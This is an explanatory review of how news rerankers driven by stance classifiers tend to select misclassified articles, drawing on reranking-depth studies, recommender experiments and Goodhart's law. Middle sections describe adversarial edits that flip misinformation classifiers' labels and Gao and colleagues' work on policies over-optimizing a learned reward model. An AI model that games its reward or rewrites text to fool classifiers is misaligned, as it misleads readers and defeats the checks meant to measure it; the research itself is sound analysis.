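Search engines also retrieve candidates with a fast method and then rerank them with a slower one. The number of documents reranked is the reranking depth. With a perfect scorer, increasing the depth could only improve the results, because every useless document could be ranked at the bottom. With an imperfect scorer, it also makes it more likely that some documents will be overrated.

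Jacob, Lindgren and colleagues (2024), in *Drowning in Documents*, tested rerankers on progressively more documents. The first version, from November 2024, reported diminishing returns and then worse results beyond a certain depth. It also reported that rerankers frequently gave high scores to documents that shared neither words nor meaning with the query. The abstract of the July 2025 revision is milder, describing early improvements and then a gradual decline that can make results worse. The finding about unrelated documents is the closest match to the unusual articles that a viewpoint score favours, but it deserves less weight because the revised abstract omits it.

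The decline also varies by query. In *Optimal Re-Ranking Depth*, Huo, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) measured reranking results for 1,000 queries at depths of up to 1,000 documents. Results for a question about who sings a song generally improved with depth, but results for one about the location of a county fair did not improve consistently. For some queries, deep reranking produced a worse list than the fast method. Choosing the best depth for each query with hindsight would have improved results by more than 7 per cent. When the fast method was already good, the best average depth was about 20 documents. A language model judged relevance, so the judgements may contain some of the same mistakes the rerankers make.

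Results from smaller experiments differ on where the decline begins and whether there is one. In *BRIGHT+* (2025), a small reranker did worse with 100 candidates than with 10, and worse than no reranking. *Single-Turn LLM Reformulation Powered Multi-Stage Hybrid Re-Ranking for Tip-of-the-Tongue Known-Item Retrieval* (2026) found the best results at 50 candidates and more noise than relevance between 100 and 300. *KhyontekAI at CheckThat! 2026* (2026), which matched social media claims to scientific papers, found little difference between depths of 20 and 100. *Training Documents Reranker with Search Rubrics for Deep Research Agent* (2026) reports a decline after 30 or 40 documents, but this probably has a different cause, since its reranker reads all the documents at once and may handle long inputs poorly.

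These experiments can't isolate the effect of selecting errors, because a deeper pool also contains worse documents. The fast method's low ranking of those documents is useful evidence, and a reranker that ignores the ranking discards it. A news site that enlarges its candidate pool to find stronger opposition would add articles less closely related to the issue and also give the classifier more chances to misread one.

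*Language Model Re-rankers are Steered by Lexical Similarities* (Hagström, Nie and colleagues, 2025) compared six rerankers with BM25, a decades-old formula that matches words. One test paired fact-checked claims with possible evidence from the web. The six put a correct passage first for 65 to 73 per cent of the claims, and BM25 did so for 66 per cent. All six agreed with BM25's choice more often than with the correct one. They failed mainly when the right passage shared few words with the claim and a wrong one shared many. More specific instructions raised GPT-4o, the best of the six, from 73 to 83 per cent, so part of the weakness is fixable. Because these errors depend on the text's wording, the assumption that errors are independent is doubtful for news. A reranker that looks for opposition to the ban by wording would favour whichever article repeats the opponents' words most.

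Scores can also cluster near 0 and 1 when a reranker writes out its reasoning first. Jedidi, Chuang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't "Overthink" Passage Reranking*, trained two rerankers on the same data, one that judged each passage directly and one that reasoned in writing before judging. The reasoning version scored 29.0 per cent of passages above 0.9 and almost none between 0.1 and 0.9. The direct version scored 19.7 per cent above 0.9 and 11.4 per cent between 0.1 and 0.9. For a query about treating a jammed finger, both versions scored a passage that mainly explained how a jammed finger differs from a broken one. The reasoning version described the passage as "somewhat relevant" but ended with a yes and scored it 0.999, while the direct version scored it 0.374.

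The reasoning version gave higher scores, but a smaller share of the passages it scored above 0.5 were relevant (65.9 per cent, compared with 71.4 per cent for the direct version on the same test queries). It also ranked passages less well, though averaging its scores over eight attempts recovered part of the loss. Stance classifiers that reason step by step, as Gemini did in the Korean tests, may have the same problem. If so, a mild objection to the ban, a furious attack on it and a misread column could all score 0.999, and the reranker could not separate them.

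Maximizing a score can work against the goal even when the scorer works as intended. LeVine and Varjavand (2025), in *Relevance Isn't All You Need*, found that rerankers that maximized relevance alone gave a chatbot more relevant documents but led to worse answers. The evidence is thin because the study used only 107 questions and had a language model judge both relevance and answers.

### When high confidence is a good guide

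If a classifier is well calibrated, choosing the articles with the highest scores reduces false positives, because the classifier is right more often when its probabilities are higher. In the pool where 80 of the 170 articles with the opposing label were genuine, ten drawn at random would include 4.7 genuine articles on average, and the ten most relevant would include only 0.9 if relevance strongly followed agreement. The ten with the highest probabilities would include 9.5 if those probabilities averaged 0.95 and were well calibrated, which would make score maximization by far the best of the three methods.

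The argument requires calibration to hold among the few highest-scoring articles, which the usual checks do not establish. They group articles with similar scores into bands and compare each band's average score with its average true viewpoint. In the pool with 100 odd articles, the band of the top 100 would look sound because its average true viewpoint of 2.05 is well above that of the rest of the pool. But the top ten articles average only 0.82, while the other 90 in the band average about 2.19. Recalibrating would often leave those ten at the top. Platt scaling, a common method, adjusts probabilities without changing their order, as does the correction that Fan and colleagues propose for maximization bias.

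Whether the argument holds for a pool depends on how many unusual articles the pool contains and how badly the classifier misreads them. The table shows the effect of changing each of these separately in the invented pool of 10,000 articles.

| Odd articles | Standard deviation of the error on them | Correlation of score and true viewpoint | Odd articles in the top 10 | Average true viewpoint of the top 10 |
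|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 0.89 | 0 | 3.01 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.89 | 0.7 | 2.95 |
| 10 | 3 | 0.89 | 1.3 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 3 | 0.86 | 9.2 | 0.82 |

In the first three pools, choosing the highest-scoring articles works well, but in the last it mostly selects misread ones. The correlation over the whole pool is nearly the same in all four, so a test on a random sample could easily miss the difference. To find out which kind of pool a site has, people would need to read and label the highest-scoring articles.

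## When text or a ranking policy is optimized against the classifier

A reranker that chooses from a fixed pool can exploit only errors the classifier has already made. That limit disappears when a system makes changes and keeps those that raise the classifier's score.

How much an optimizer can exploit the classifier's errors depends on what it can change. If it can only choose among existing articles, the damage is limited to the worst errors in the pool. A site can also train a ranking policy, a model that learns to choose what to show in order to increase a reward. If the reward includes the viewpoint score, the policy learns over many lists which kinds of article score well. The text itself can also be optimized. For example, a language model might write 50 headlines for one article, and the site might display the one with the highest viewpoint score. This raises the score without changing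 the article's viewpoint.

In the invented pool of 10,000 articles, the error on an ordinary article had a standard deviation of 0.5. The highest-scoring of 50 ordinary articles scores 2.5 on average and has a true viewpoint of 2.0. If a single article with a viewpoint of 0 instead has 50 headlines with the same meaning, and each wording gets its own independent error, the highest-scoring headline scores 1.1 on average, all of which is error.

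If the site chose the highest-scoring of 50 headlines for every ordinary article, their scores would all rise by about 1.1 and their order would hardly change. But the error on odd articles, such as press reviews, had a standard deviation of 3. Choosing among 50 headlines would add about 6.7 to the score of one of these articles, enough to put it ahead of nearly any ordinary article.

### Small edits that change the label

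The closest measurements of text optimization come from tests of misinformation classifiers. *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment* (Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion, 2023) introduces BODEGA, a benchmark that tests whether small edits that preserve a text's meaning change the label a classifier gives it. Its four yes-or-no tasks are to decide whether a news article is hyperpartisan, whether a sentence from the news uses a propaganda technique, whether evidence refutes a claim, and whether a Twitter thread began with a rumour. Each task has about 400 texts to attack.

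The team trained four classifiers, from a small neural network to a 7-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma. Eight published programs then altered the texts, most by trying one edit after another, guided by the classifier's score. Each edited text gets a success score from 0 to 1, the product of three values: whether the label changed, how close the meaning stayed to the original, and how close the spelling stayed. A complete rewrite therefore scores close to 0 even if it changes the label.

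On hyperpartisan news, the best program changed the label of 90 per cent of the articles, averaged over the four classifiers, while keeping about 97 per cent of their characters. The best rate for propaganda sentences was 84 per cent. A stricter version of the test included only texts that the classifier had correctly flagged, and the program had to make them pass as credible. The table gives the success rates on this stricter test for the program that did best on news.

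| Classifier | Hyperpartisan news | Propaganda | Refuted claims | Rumours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network | 96% | 94% | 85% | 95% |
| BERT | 95% | 79% | 62% | 69% |
| Gemma, 2 billion parameters | 95% | 85% | 76% | 93% |
| Gemma, 7 billion parameters | 55% | 78% | 80% | 100% |

The larger language models were often easier to fool than BERT, most clearly on claims and rumours. On hyperpartisan news, however, the largest model was the hardest to fool, and the program needed about 2,300 attempts per article against it, compared with 750 against BERT. Przybyła and colleagues leave the reason open. All four classifiers are small by today's standards, so the pattern may not hold for current models.

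The news labels in this test come from ratings of whole outlets rather than the stance of individual articles, so a changed label may only mean that the article no longer has its outlet's style. Nobody appears to have run such a test on a stance classifier that feeds a news reranker.

The edits were often trivial. In one sentence about hurricane damage in Puerto Rico, replacing "homes" with "houses" was enough to change the classifier's decision. The team read the 20 best-scoring edits for each task, all made against the small network, which was the easiest to fool. Of the 20 edited news articles, 19 kept their overall message. In 13 of those, the damage was confined to a few minor sentences, but it could still introduce a false fact, as when east Aleppo became south Aleppo in a report on the Syrian war. A publisher who cared about accuracy could not use that edit, but a program that optimizes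 only the score is not penalized for it.

### The CheckThat! 2024 competition

BODEGA became the basis of a competition at CLEF, a European evaluation conference. *Overview of the CLEF-2024 CheckThat! Lab Task 6* (Przybyła, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes how six teams attacked classifiers for the four BODEGA tasks and for tweets about COVID-19. The organizers also included a RoBERTa model with adversarial training, meant to be harder to fool. They had attacked it with the program that did best on news in BODEGA, then added the successful edits to its training data.

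Hardening helped against the older attack program, which changed the label of 96 per cent of the news articles for BERT and 67 per cent for the hardened RoBERTa. It did not help much against newer methods, with which the two leading teams changed 99 and 100 per cent of the hardened model's labels on news.

But the automatic ranking was a poor guide to whether edits kept the original meaning. Annotators compared 100 edits from each team with the originals, all from the fact-checking task and all successful against the hardened RoBERTa. They judged that 11 per cent of the winning team's edits and 7 per cent of the runner-up's kept the meaning. The automatic measure of meaning had given those teams' edits on the same task 0.82 and 0.84 out of 1. The annotators judged that 99 per cent of the edits from the team ranked last kept the meaning.

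The competition was also an example of Goodhart's law, because the teams optimized a measure of similarity that did not match what readers saw. One wrong word tends to matter more in fact-checking, where changing a year can make a true claim false, than in a long news article. Still, a success rate near 100 per cent overstates how often an edit preserves the meaning for readers.

The runners-up, Fazla, Krauter and colleagues, later examined their own method in *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025). They report a success rate above 99 per cent, with about 5 per cent of the words changed in hyperpartisan articles. Of the edits that the competition's annotators had read, 63 per cent changed the meaning and 30 per cent made no sense. The researchers suspect that their method chose replacement words that fitted the surrounding sentence,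 regardless of the original word.

### Fewer attempts and ordinary rewriting

On most platforms, an outsider could not make hundreds or thousands of attempts per text, so Przybyła, McGill and Saggion (2024) allowed only 50 in *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models*. Under that limit, two of the older methods changed none of a BERT classifier's labels on hyperpartisan news, and a third, which the team had adapted to the limit, changed 11 per cent. A method that used a language model to rephrase passages changed 30 per cent, and a more cautious version, which applied the rephrasings bit by bit, changed 18.5 per cent. Linguists compared the cautious version's news edits with those of the best older method, but saw only 44 pairs. In the cases where they had a preference, they chose the cautious version's edits as better at keeping the meaning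 75 per cent of the time.

The language model received ordinary editing requests, such as to simplify a passage or make it less formal, with no mention of a classifier. The rephrasings became attacks because the program kept the ones that lowered the score for the original label. A headline generator that a site tunes for a high viewpoint score would work the same way, even if nobody at the site wanted to mislead the classifier.

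Such a site would also have an advantage over outsiders. The experiments assume that the attacker sees the classifier's numerical score, which platforms seldom reveal. A site's own headline system can read the score directly and as often as needed. A publisher that depends on traffic from the slot for opposing views has an incentive to run the same search, but it would usually have less information.

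Changing a text's form can cause classification errors even without an adversarial search. *Toward a Safer Web* (2025) turned 5,000 false and 2,000 factual headlines into summaries, translations and multiple-choice questions, and found serious weaknesses in a language model that judged whether they were true. A model that writes summaries can also add invented facts that make a false headline more believable. A reranker can therefore score an article and its generated summary differently, and the reader may see only the summary.

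### A policy trained on a learned reward

Search over policies has been measured for longer, though in chatbots and not in news. Developers train a chatbot's reward model to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied what happens as a language model's answers score higher and higher on such a model. Collecting enough human judgements would have been expensive, so they used a large reward model in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, most of which they used to train smaller reward models. They then optimized answers against a small model and used the large one to measure the answers' true quality.

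The experiments used two optimization methods. In best-of-*n* sampling, the language model writes *n* answers and the system keeps the one with the highest reward. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself so that high-reward answers become more likely. With both methods, the reward generally kept rising, while true quality rose at first and then fell.

The curves have simple formulas. Let *d* be the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the distribution of answers has moved from the original model's. True quality, counted from the starting level, was

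best-of-*n*: *d*(α − β*d*)

reinforcement learning: *d*(α − β ln *d*)

where α describes the early gain and β the damage that builds up later. The best-of-*n* curve peaks at *d* = α/(2β) and is back at its starting level at α/β, so the best stopping point is exactly halfway. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at about 37 per cent of the distance to the point where all the gain is gone. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula from experiments with up to 1,000 answers and then tested it with up to 60,000, where it still fitted.

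Normally distributed noise alone would not have made true quality fall, so Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to extremal Goodhart, in which optimization produces answers unlike those the reward model learned from. In their example, a reward model learns that longer answers are better, which is true over the usual range of lengths, and then rewards answers that are far too long.

Larger reward models and more training data delayed the decline. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly learned anything. A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion, but it did not exploit the reward model more.

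These results come from GPT-3-generation models, and another model scored the "true" quality. The setup leaves out any gap between what people choose in a comparison and what they want.

Later work is mostly theoretical and concerns when the decline happens. Gao and colleagues had found that a common safeguard, a penalty on KL divergence, did no more than stopping early would. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso explained in 2024 how such a penalty can fail. Majka and El-Mhamdi summarize their proof as showing that when rewards are heavy-tailed, there is always a policy with an extremely high reward, a low penalty and low true quality.

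Majka and El-Mhamdi give an example in which large errors occur mostly where the goal is small. In that example, the true value falls faster as selection gets stricter if the tail is lighter. Doubling the score threshold cuts the expected true value to about a quarter with a tail exponent of 3, and to about an eighth with an exponent of 4.

### What carries over to a news ranker

Best-of-*n* sampling carries over most directly to news reranking. Gao and colleagues also call it "reranking", and a reranker that shows the highest-scoring article in a pool does the same thing with human-written articles. For best-of-*n* the KL divergence is ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, so its square root, *d*, is about 1.4 for a pool of 20 articles and 2.9 for a pool of 10,000. Making the pool 500 times larger only doubles *d*. Whether *d* passes the peak depends on α and β, which nobody seems to have estimated for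 a viewpoint classifier, and the values for chatbots can't be used in their place.

Results from reinforcement learning apply less well to rankers, because a chatbot can write answers unlike any its reward model was trained on, while a ranker can only choose among existing articles. If the reward is the sum of the articles' viewpoint scores, sorting by score already gives the highest possible reward for a given pool. Training a ranker therefore adds little risk as long as the scores and the pool stay fixed.

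The candidate articles and their rewards may change as a ranking policy is optimized. If the policy controls retrieval, it picks three articles from a whole archive instead of from 20. It may learn that a certain outlet or format earns high scores and favour that outlet's new articles before the classifier has scored them, which would spread one error over many articles. The rewards may also depend on what readers do next. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that the strong form of Goodhart's law could apply to almost any algorithm that changes the complex environment it runs in, and a news ranker changes both what people read and what publishers find worth writing.

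Most sites would combine the viewpoint score with relevance in the reward, which keeps the policy from selecting bizarre articles that no reader would open. But a policy trained on both could also learn to favour misclassified articles that agree with the reader, as a label quota does.

A system that also writes the headlines or summaries no longer differs much from a chatbot. It can produce text unlike anything in the classifier's training data, so the decline that Gao and colleagues measured could realistically occur, although its size for headlines is unknown.

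### Whether a ranker without intent is an adversary

It is unclear which kind of Goodhart's law applies to a ranker, because a sorting rule has no intentions and a trained ranker probably has none that matter here. Manheim and Garrabrant reserve the adversarial kind for cases where an agent whose goals differ from the regulator's causes the measure to stop tracking the regulator's goal. The regulator is whoever uses the measure to make decisions, here the news site. One subtype requires the agent to act knowing that the regulator will select on the measure. Unlike a ranker, a publisher who rewords an article to get it selected fits this subtype.

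Gao and colleagues similarly reserve the term "adversarial Goodhart" for policies that actively manipulate the measure, which they thought the models of 2022 were too weak to do. On this reading, a ranker that picks misclassified articles is a case of strong selection, or what Demski and Garrabrant call "optimizing too hard".

However, a trained ranker can also fit what Manheim and Garrabrant call a non-causal cobra effect. In this category, a regulator gives an agent an incentive to raise a measure, so the agent's goal becomes its old goal plus the measure. The agent then selects so hard that the measure stops tracking what the regulator wanted. A ranker that first learned from clicks and then had the viewpoint score added to its reward has this combined objective. If a ranker counts as an agent, its errors are classified as adversarial, though the mechanism is still regressional or extremal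 selection.

Causal Goodhart mattered little while the articles were fixed, but a site that tunes its own headlines can raise the classifier's score without changing an article's viewpoint. Manheim and Garrabrant call this metric manipulation and give the example of a teacher who changes students' grades. They add that the case would be different if the teacher were an agent under someone else's supervision. Similarly, a misleading headline would be causal Goodhart if the site's software wrote it and adversarial Goodhart if the publisher did.

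Readers get the same wrong article either way, so what the failure is called matters less to them than whether the errors return after a repair. When the articles don't change, correcting the classifier on a misread press review solves the problem for that review. But if the site then retrains its ranking policy or headline generator against the corrected classifier, training can find the remaining errors, even if nobody intends it to.

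## What recommender experiments have measured

A reranker promotes misclassified articles if the classifier's error rate is higher among the articles shown than among those left out. No published experiment on news recommenders appears to have compared these two rates. The experiments measured other things, and their value as evidence depends on whether the lists were judged independently of the labels or scores used to produce them.

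| Experiment | What the ranking optimized | What judged the result | Independent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danish news, simulated lists | A target mix of sentiment and party mentions | The same sentiment and party labels | No |
| German migration news, audit of four recommenders | Predicted interest | Machine stance labels | Partly |
| Korean news, ten simulated readers | Relevance and a mix of predicted stances | Spread of political camps, probably from human labels | Probably |
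| Dutch opinion pieces, simulated lists | Distance between frames | Distance between topics | Partly |
| Dutch opinion pieces, 2,076 readers | Distance between frames | Clicks, completed articles, favourites | Yes |
| Social media feeds, two trials | Less hostility, more news and similar goals | Surveys of users | Yes |

### Lists that match their target exactly

D-RDW, the recommender that Li and colleagues built, starts from a reader, moves to an article that this reader opened, then to someone else who opened it, and then to another article in that person's history. From the articles it reaches, it picks 20 that fit a target mix. In the main test, the mix was 20 per cent negative articles, 30 per cent somewhat negative, 30 per cent somewhat positive and 20 per cent positive. The target also required 15 per cent of the list to mention government parties, 15 per cent opposition parties,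 15 per cent both, 15 per cent independent or foreign parties, and 40 per cent no party.

The team drew up lists for 15,339 readers from a pool of more than 4,400 articles in a Danish news dataset. It compared D-RDW with three neural recommenders, with and without reranking. One measure was the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all groups have equal shares and approaches 1 when one group has nearly everything. The target mix has a Gini of 0.133 for sentiment and 0.250 for parties. D-RDW matched both values exactly. So did all three neural recommenders when reranked with greedy KL, which fills the list one article at a time and keeps its mix as close to the target as possible. Without reranking, the neural recommenders scored between 0.54 and 0.65 for sentiment and about 0.88 for parties.

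An exact match shows that the algorithm met its constraints, but not what the articles contained, because the scoring used the same labels as the constraints. The experiment used party mentions as a proxy for viewpoints, so a column that only attacks the opposition takes one of the places reserved for the opposition. The sentiment labels came from a ready-made model trained on tweets, and the paper does not report the model's accuracy on Danish news.

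The target also relied heavily on rare labels. Only 0.88 per cent of the pool, about 39 articles, mentioned opposition parties alone, but the target gave them 15 per cent of every list. Articles labelled positive made up 2.48 per cent of the pool and had to fill 20 per cent of the list, eight times their share of the pool. If, to take an invented figure, the sentiment model wrongly labelled 1 per cent of non-positive articles as positive, about 40 per cent of the "positive" labels would be wrong. Misclassified articles would then fill roughly the same share of the places reserved for positive articles, even if the reranker picked among those labelled positive at random.

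Li and colleagues measured one property that they had deliberately left out of the target, the article's category. D-RDW's category Gini was 0.798, which is within the range of the unadjusted neural recommenders (0.791 to 0.832) and worse than a random list's 0.756. The large gains therefore appeared on the properties that the algorithm was set to match. Category indicates little about viewpoint, however, so this comparison can't show whether the sentiment and party labels were right.

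*Informfully Recommenders* (2025), a testing framework by the same four researchers, extends the approach to three news collections in different languages, using the same rerankers and kinds of target. It also simulates a reader whose clicks depend on sentiment and party, so the labels can influence the simulated clicks as well as the selection and the scoring.

Researchers work this way because, according to *How public datasets constrain the development of diversity-aware news recommender systems* (2025), no ready-made tool detects the viewpoints in an article. Labelling enough articles by hand to train a recommender is slow and expensive, and non-experts are likely to label inconsistently because the concept of diversity is unclear.

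### Why a perfect score can hide wrong labels

A site that knows its classifier's error rates might hope to correct the score. Epidemiologists do this when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Let *s* be the true share of opposing articles and *p* the share labelled as opposing. The true positive rate, TPR, is the share of genuine opposing articles that get the label, and the false positive rate, FPR, is the share of other articles that get it. Then

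*p* = TPR · *s* + FPR · (1 − *s*)

and solving for *s* gives

*s* = (*p* − FPR)/(TPR − FPR)

The formula works on the invented pool of 1,000 articles, where TPR is 0.8, FPR is 0.1 and 170 articles have the label. It gives (0.17 − 0.1)/(0.8 − 0.1) = 0.1, which matches the 100 articles that are actually opposing. For a list of ten articles that all have the label, it gives (1 − 0.1)/(0.8 − 0.1) = 1.29, or 129 per cent of the list, which is impossible.

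The result is impossible because the error rates apply to the whole pool, while the reranker chose the list by label. Every article on the list is labeled as opposing, whether or not the label is correct, so both TPR and FPR are 100 per cent among the displayed articles and the formula becomes 0/0. A list of ten articles labeled as opposing could therefore contain any number of genuinely opposing ones. In the earlier quota model, the average number ranged from 0.9 to 4.7.

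A mixed list is more misleading because the corrected figure looks reasonable. Suppose a list of 20 reserves four places for articles labelled as opposing and fills the other 16 with unlabelled ones. The formula gives (0.2 − 0.1)/0.7, or 14 per cent. If relevance is unrelated to viewpoint, the true share is about 11 per cent, since the four labelled articles include about 1.9 genuine ones and the other 16 add about 0.4. If the false positives are one standard deviation more relevant than the genuine ones, and all other articles are as relevant as the false positives, the true share is about 1.4 per cent. The corrected estimate would then be ten times too high, and the error could not be detected from these figures.

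The correction is still valid for articles drawn at random from the pool. Applying it to a ranked list requires an error rate that can only come from human labels of the displayed articles.

### A second model as judge

A different model brought in to score the lists can share the reranker's mistakes. The best measurements of this come from search engines. *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges* (Meng, Mo and colleagues, 2026) used each of eight rerankers to judge which passages were relevant to a query. The rerankers came from three families: monoT5, RankLLaMA and Rank1, which writes out its reasoning before it decides. Each judge scored nine search systems, which were the word-matching formula BM25 alone and BM25 followed by each of the eight rerankers.

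Every judge favoured the results of its own reranker and of others in its family. With the 7-billion-parameter version of RankLLaMA as judge, that version ranked first and the 13-billion version second. The order reversed when the larger version was the judge. The monoT5 and RankLLaMA judges also rated each other's families above Rank1, and sometimes placed Rank1 close to BM25 alone, although human assessors found a large difference between the two. On the 2019 test queries, the human assessments gave BM25 a score of 0.25 and BM25 with Rank1 about 0.40, on a standard quality measure that runs from 0 to 1.

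The Rank1 judges agreed with human assessors nearly as well as a dedicated judge built on GPT-4o did (Cohen's kappa of 0.38 to 0.48, compared with 0.42 to 0.50), so this bias did not come from generally poor judgement. A judge can agree well with humans on average and still overrate the passages that a related reranker moves to the top, because it tends to overrate them for the same reasons the reranker does. A stance classifier that scores lists it helped to select has the same problem, and replacing it with a larger model from the same family may not help much. Nobody seems to have run this experiment on stance labels.

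Alam and colleagues audited four recommenders that never used the articles' stance labels, so the labels could act as an outside check. Scores ran from −1 (all articles labelled as against refugees) to +1 (all labelled as in favour). On whether refugees should come to Germany, the whole collection averaged −0.050 and the articles that readers had chosen averaged −0.109. Recommendations from Word2vec, which compares the meanings of words, averaged −0.165. Those from RippleNet, the only one of the four that does not compare texts, averaged −0.082.

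Alam and colleagues conclude that text-based recommenders amplify readers' opinions. They may be right, but the stance classifier and these recommenders use the same text. If the classifier labels articles partly by vocabulary, it will tend to give similarly worded articles the same label whatever they argue. Text-based recommenders also retrieve similarly worded articles, so the label scores could show amplification even if the recommendations had no consistent stance. RippleNet's lack of a correlation fits either explanation.

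### A Korean test with human labels

Lee and colleagues come closest to an independent test of a news reranker that uses stance. They collected new articles on four issues from 2024, including propaganda broadcasts to North Korea and two impeachment motions, and the annotators of K-News-Stance labelled the articles by hand. For each of ten simulated readers, a program retrieved the 20 articles most similar to a starting article. MMR then reordered them, once by text similarity alone and once with the stances that the team's classifier predicted.

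The team measured each list's diversity as the entropy of its political camps, −Σ *q*ᵢ log *q*ᵢ, where *q*ᵢ is the share of articles in camp *i* (progressive, moderate or conservative). Entropy is 0 when all articles belong to one camp and highest when the three camps have equal shares.

| Ranking | Diversity, 5 articles | Diversity, 10 articles |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity only | 0.535 | 0.723 |
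| MMR on text | 0.622 | 0.764 |
| MMR with predicted stances | 0.647 | 0.793 |

MMR on text, which uses no stance labels, produced 78 per cent of the total increase for lists of five and 59 per cent for lists of ten. The predicted stances added 0.025 and 0.029 respectively and hardly changed the share of relevant articles.

These additions are small for a sample of ten readers. If the entropy is in bits, a list of five articles split four to one between two camps has an entropy of 0.72, and a list split three to two has an entropy of 0.97. Changing one article in one reader's list could therefore raise the ten-reader average by 0.025. Lee and colleagues call the case study a proof of concept and report no margins of error for it.

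The paper doesn't say explicitly whether the entropy calculation used the human labels or the predicted ones. Human labels existed for these articles, so they were probably used. If so, the gain is real in that it persisted despite the classifier's errors, which affected nearly one in three articles on the main test set. If the calculation used predicted labels, it has the same flaw as the Danish test, because the reranker would have been scored on variety in its own labels.

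The case study does not include a ranking based on perfect labels, which would show how much diversity is lost to classification errors. If correct stances had raised the score for five articles to 0.66, for example, the classifier would have achieved most of the possible gain; at 0.85, it would have achieved little of it. An entropy score can also rise when individual labels are wrong, since an article labeled conservative may be moderate and still add variety to a list of progressive articles.

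Lee and colleagues had human labels for the articles and could obtain a prediction for each, so they could have compared errors among displayed and undisplayed articles by counting the mismatches in each group. The result would still have described mild selection, because the reranker kept five or ten of 20 candidates and had little room to concentrate errors.

### Four framing functions as one distance

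Mulder and colleagues wanted to measure how far apart two opinion pieces are in framing. Three experts in journalism and communication marked the frames in a sample article and told the team that they had relied on its structure. The title and opening paragraphs usually define the problem, the middle gives causes and judgements, and the closing paragraphs suggest remedies. The team then turned each part into a number:

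- For the problem, a topic model estimated how much of the opening belonged to each of 1,000 topics. The distance between two articles was the KL divergence between their topic mixes.
- For the causes, a commercial language service assigned each middle paragraph a category, from broad ones such as technology down to narrow ones such as portable computers. The distance depended on how little the categories of two articles overlapped.
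- For the moral judgement, the system combined the overlap in categories with the difference in sentiment, so that two paragraphs counted as far apart if they covered the same matter in opposite tones.
- For the remedies, simple rules picked out sentences with advice or recommendations, and the system compared the categories of those sentences.

One experiment combined four measures into a single distance using a weighted sum, then used maximal marginal relevance (MMR) with that distance to rerank 214 Dutch opinion pieces on four topics. As the weight moved from pure relevance to pure diversity, the average diversity score rose from 0.55 to 0.79, while relevance fell from 0.58 to 0.27.

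The diversity score measured differences in subject more than differences in viewpoint. Half of it came from the articles' positions in 20 broad subject areas, and half from the same topic model that the reranker used for its problem component. Mulder and colleagues acknowledge that this overlap may have inflated the gain. An earlier team, whose reranker did not use the topic model, reached only 0.41 on the same score. The overlap may be only part of the explanation, since the problem component accounted for just 10 to 20 per cent of the reranker's weights.

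The team chose those weights by searching for the combination that scored best. On every topic, the search gave the maximum weight of 0.4 to causes and the minimum of 0.1 to moral judgement. Moral judgement was the only one of the four that took sentiment into account, so it was probably the closest to stance, but it did little to improve a score based on subject areas.

The same experiment produced the result closest to a direct observation of extreme selection in a news reranker. When the reranker ignored relevance, the most frequently chosen article appeared in two to four times as many lists as it did when articles were ranked by relevance alone. Some publishers gained places and others disappeared from the lists. Mulder and colleagues suspect that the method amplified outliers, but they did not test this.

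An outlier could be a rare and valuable perspective or an article that did not belong in the pool. The team collected the coronavirus articles with search terms that included "virus" and "golf", which is Dutch for "wave". A column about computer viruses or a golf tournament would also have matched. It would have been far from every coronavirus article in topics and causes, so a reranker that maximizes distance would have put it in one list after another. It is unknown whether the pool contained any such column, but someone could have found out by reading the few articles that were recommended most often.

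### What readers clicked

Mulder and colleagues also tested their reranker on Blendle readers. Mulder's thesis, *Multiperspectivity in online news* (2020), describes two groups of 1,038 users who often clicked on recommendations. For two weeks, one group saw the three most relevant articles below selected pieces, and the other saw three chosen by frame distance alone. The trial covered 24 articles, 18 of them about the coronavirus.

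Readers opened at least one recommendation in 31 per cent of cases when the list was based on relevance and in 25 per cent when it was based on frames, a statistically significant difference. The click rate on individual recommendations was also lower with frames, at 8.7 per cent against 11 per cent, but that difference was not significant. The groups did not differ noticeably in how often they finished articles or marked them as favourites. In the frame-based group, articles with a thumbnail picture and articles that many others had marked as favourites got more clicks.

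Clicks are independent of the frame measure, so this trial is stronger evidence of what readers will accept than any simulated list. But clicks can't show whether an article offered another viewpoint, and the researchers didn't ask readers to judge that, which they list as a limitation.

If readers prefer false positives to genuine opposing articles, a reranker that fills its list with false positives could get a higher click rate than one that works. A site that saw no drop in clicks after adding opposing viewpoints might have readers who welcome disagreement, or the articles it added might not have opposed their views. The drop in clicks on Blendle is also hard to interpret. The diverse lists were much less relevant in the simulations, so readers may have skipped articles because they were off the subject, not because they disagreed with them.

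### Trials that surveyed users

Two recent social media trials used a better outcome measure. They reordered feeds using automatic scores, then asked people how they felt about their political opponents. Neither trial reranked news articles by stance.

*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024, published in *Science* in 2025) describes an experiment with 1,256 users of X. A browser extension used a language model to look for posts in their feeds that expressed any of eight kinds of antidemocratic attitude or hostility towards the other party. The extension moved these posts down for one group and up for another, without deleting any. According to Northeastern University, people who saw less of this material felt about two points warmer towards the opposing party on a scale from 0 to 100, and people who saw more felt about two points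 cooler.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) tested several rerankers on three platforms. Together they reduced affective polarization, the dislike of the other party relative to one's own, by 0.027 standard deviations. One ranker used automatic scores from Perspective, a tool for rating online comments, to raise posts with nuance, compassion or personal stories and lower toxic ones. It reduced polarization by 0.042 standard deviations. Another reduced it by 0.044 without scoring the viewpoints of individual articles. It mixed in posts from a hand-picked, politically balanced set of news sources until news made up as much as 15 per cent of the feed. The difference between these two results is far too small to show which ranker worked better.

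Surveys measure the combined effect of correct and mistaken reordering. If the language model used on X had mislabelled most of the posts it moved, the two groups would probably not have shifted in opposite directions. The trial is therefore good evidence that a reranker can work despite an imperfect classifier. The trial can't show how many errors reached the top of the feeds, or how much larger the effect would have been without them.

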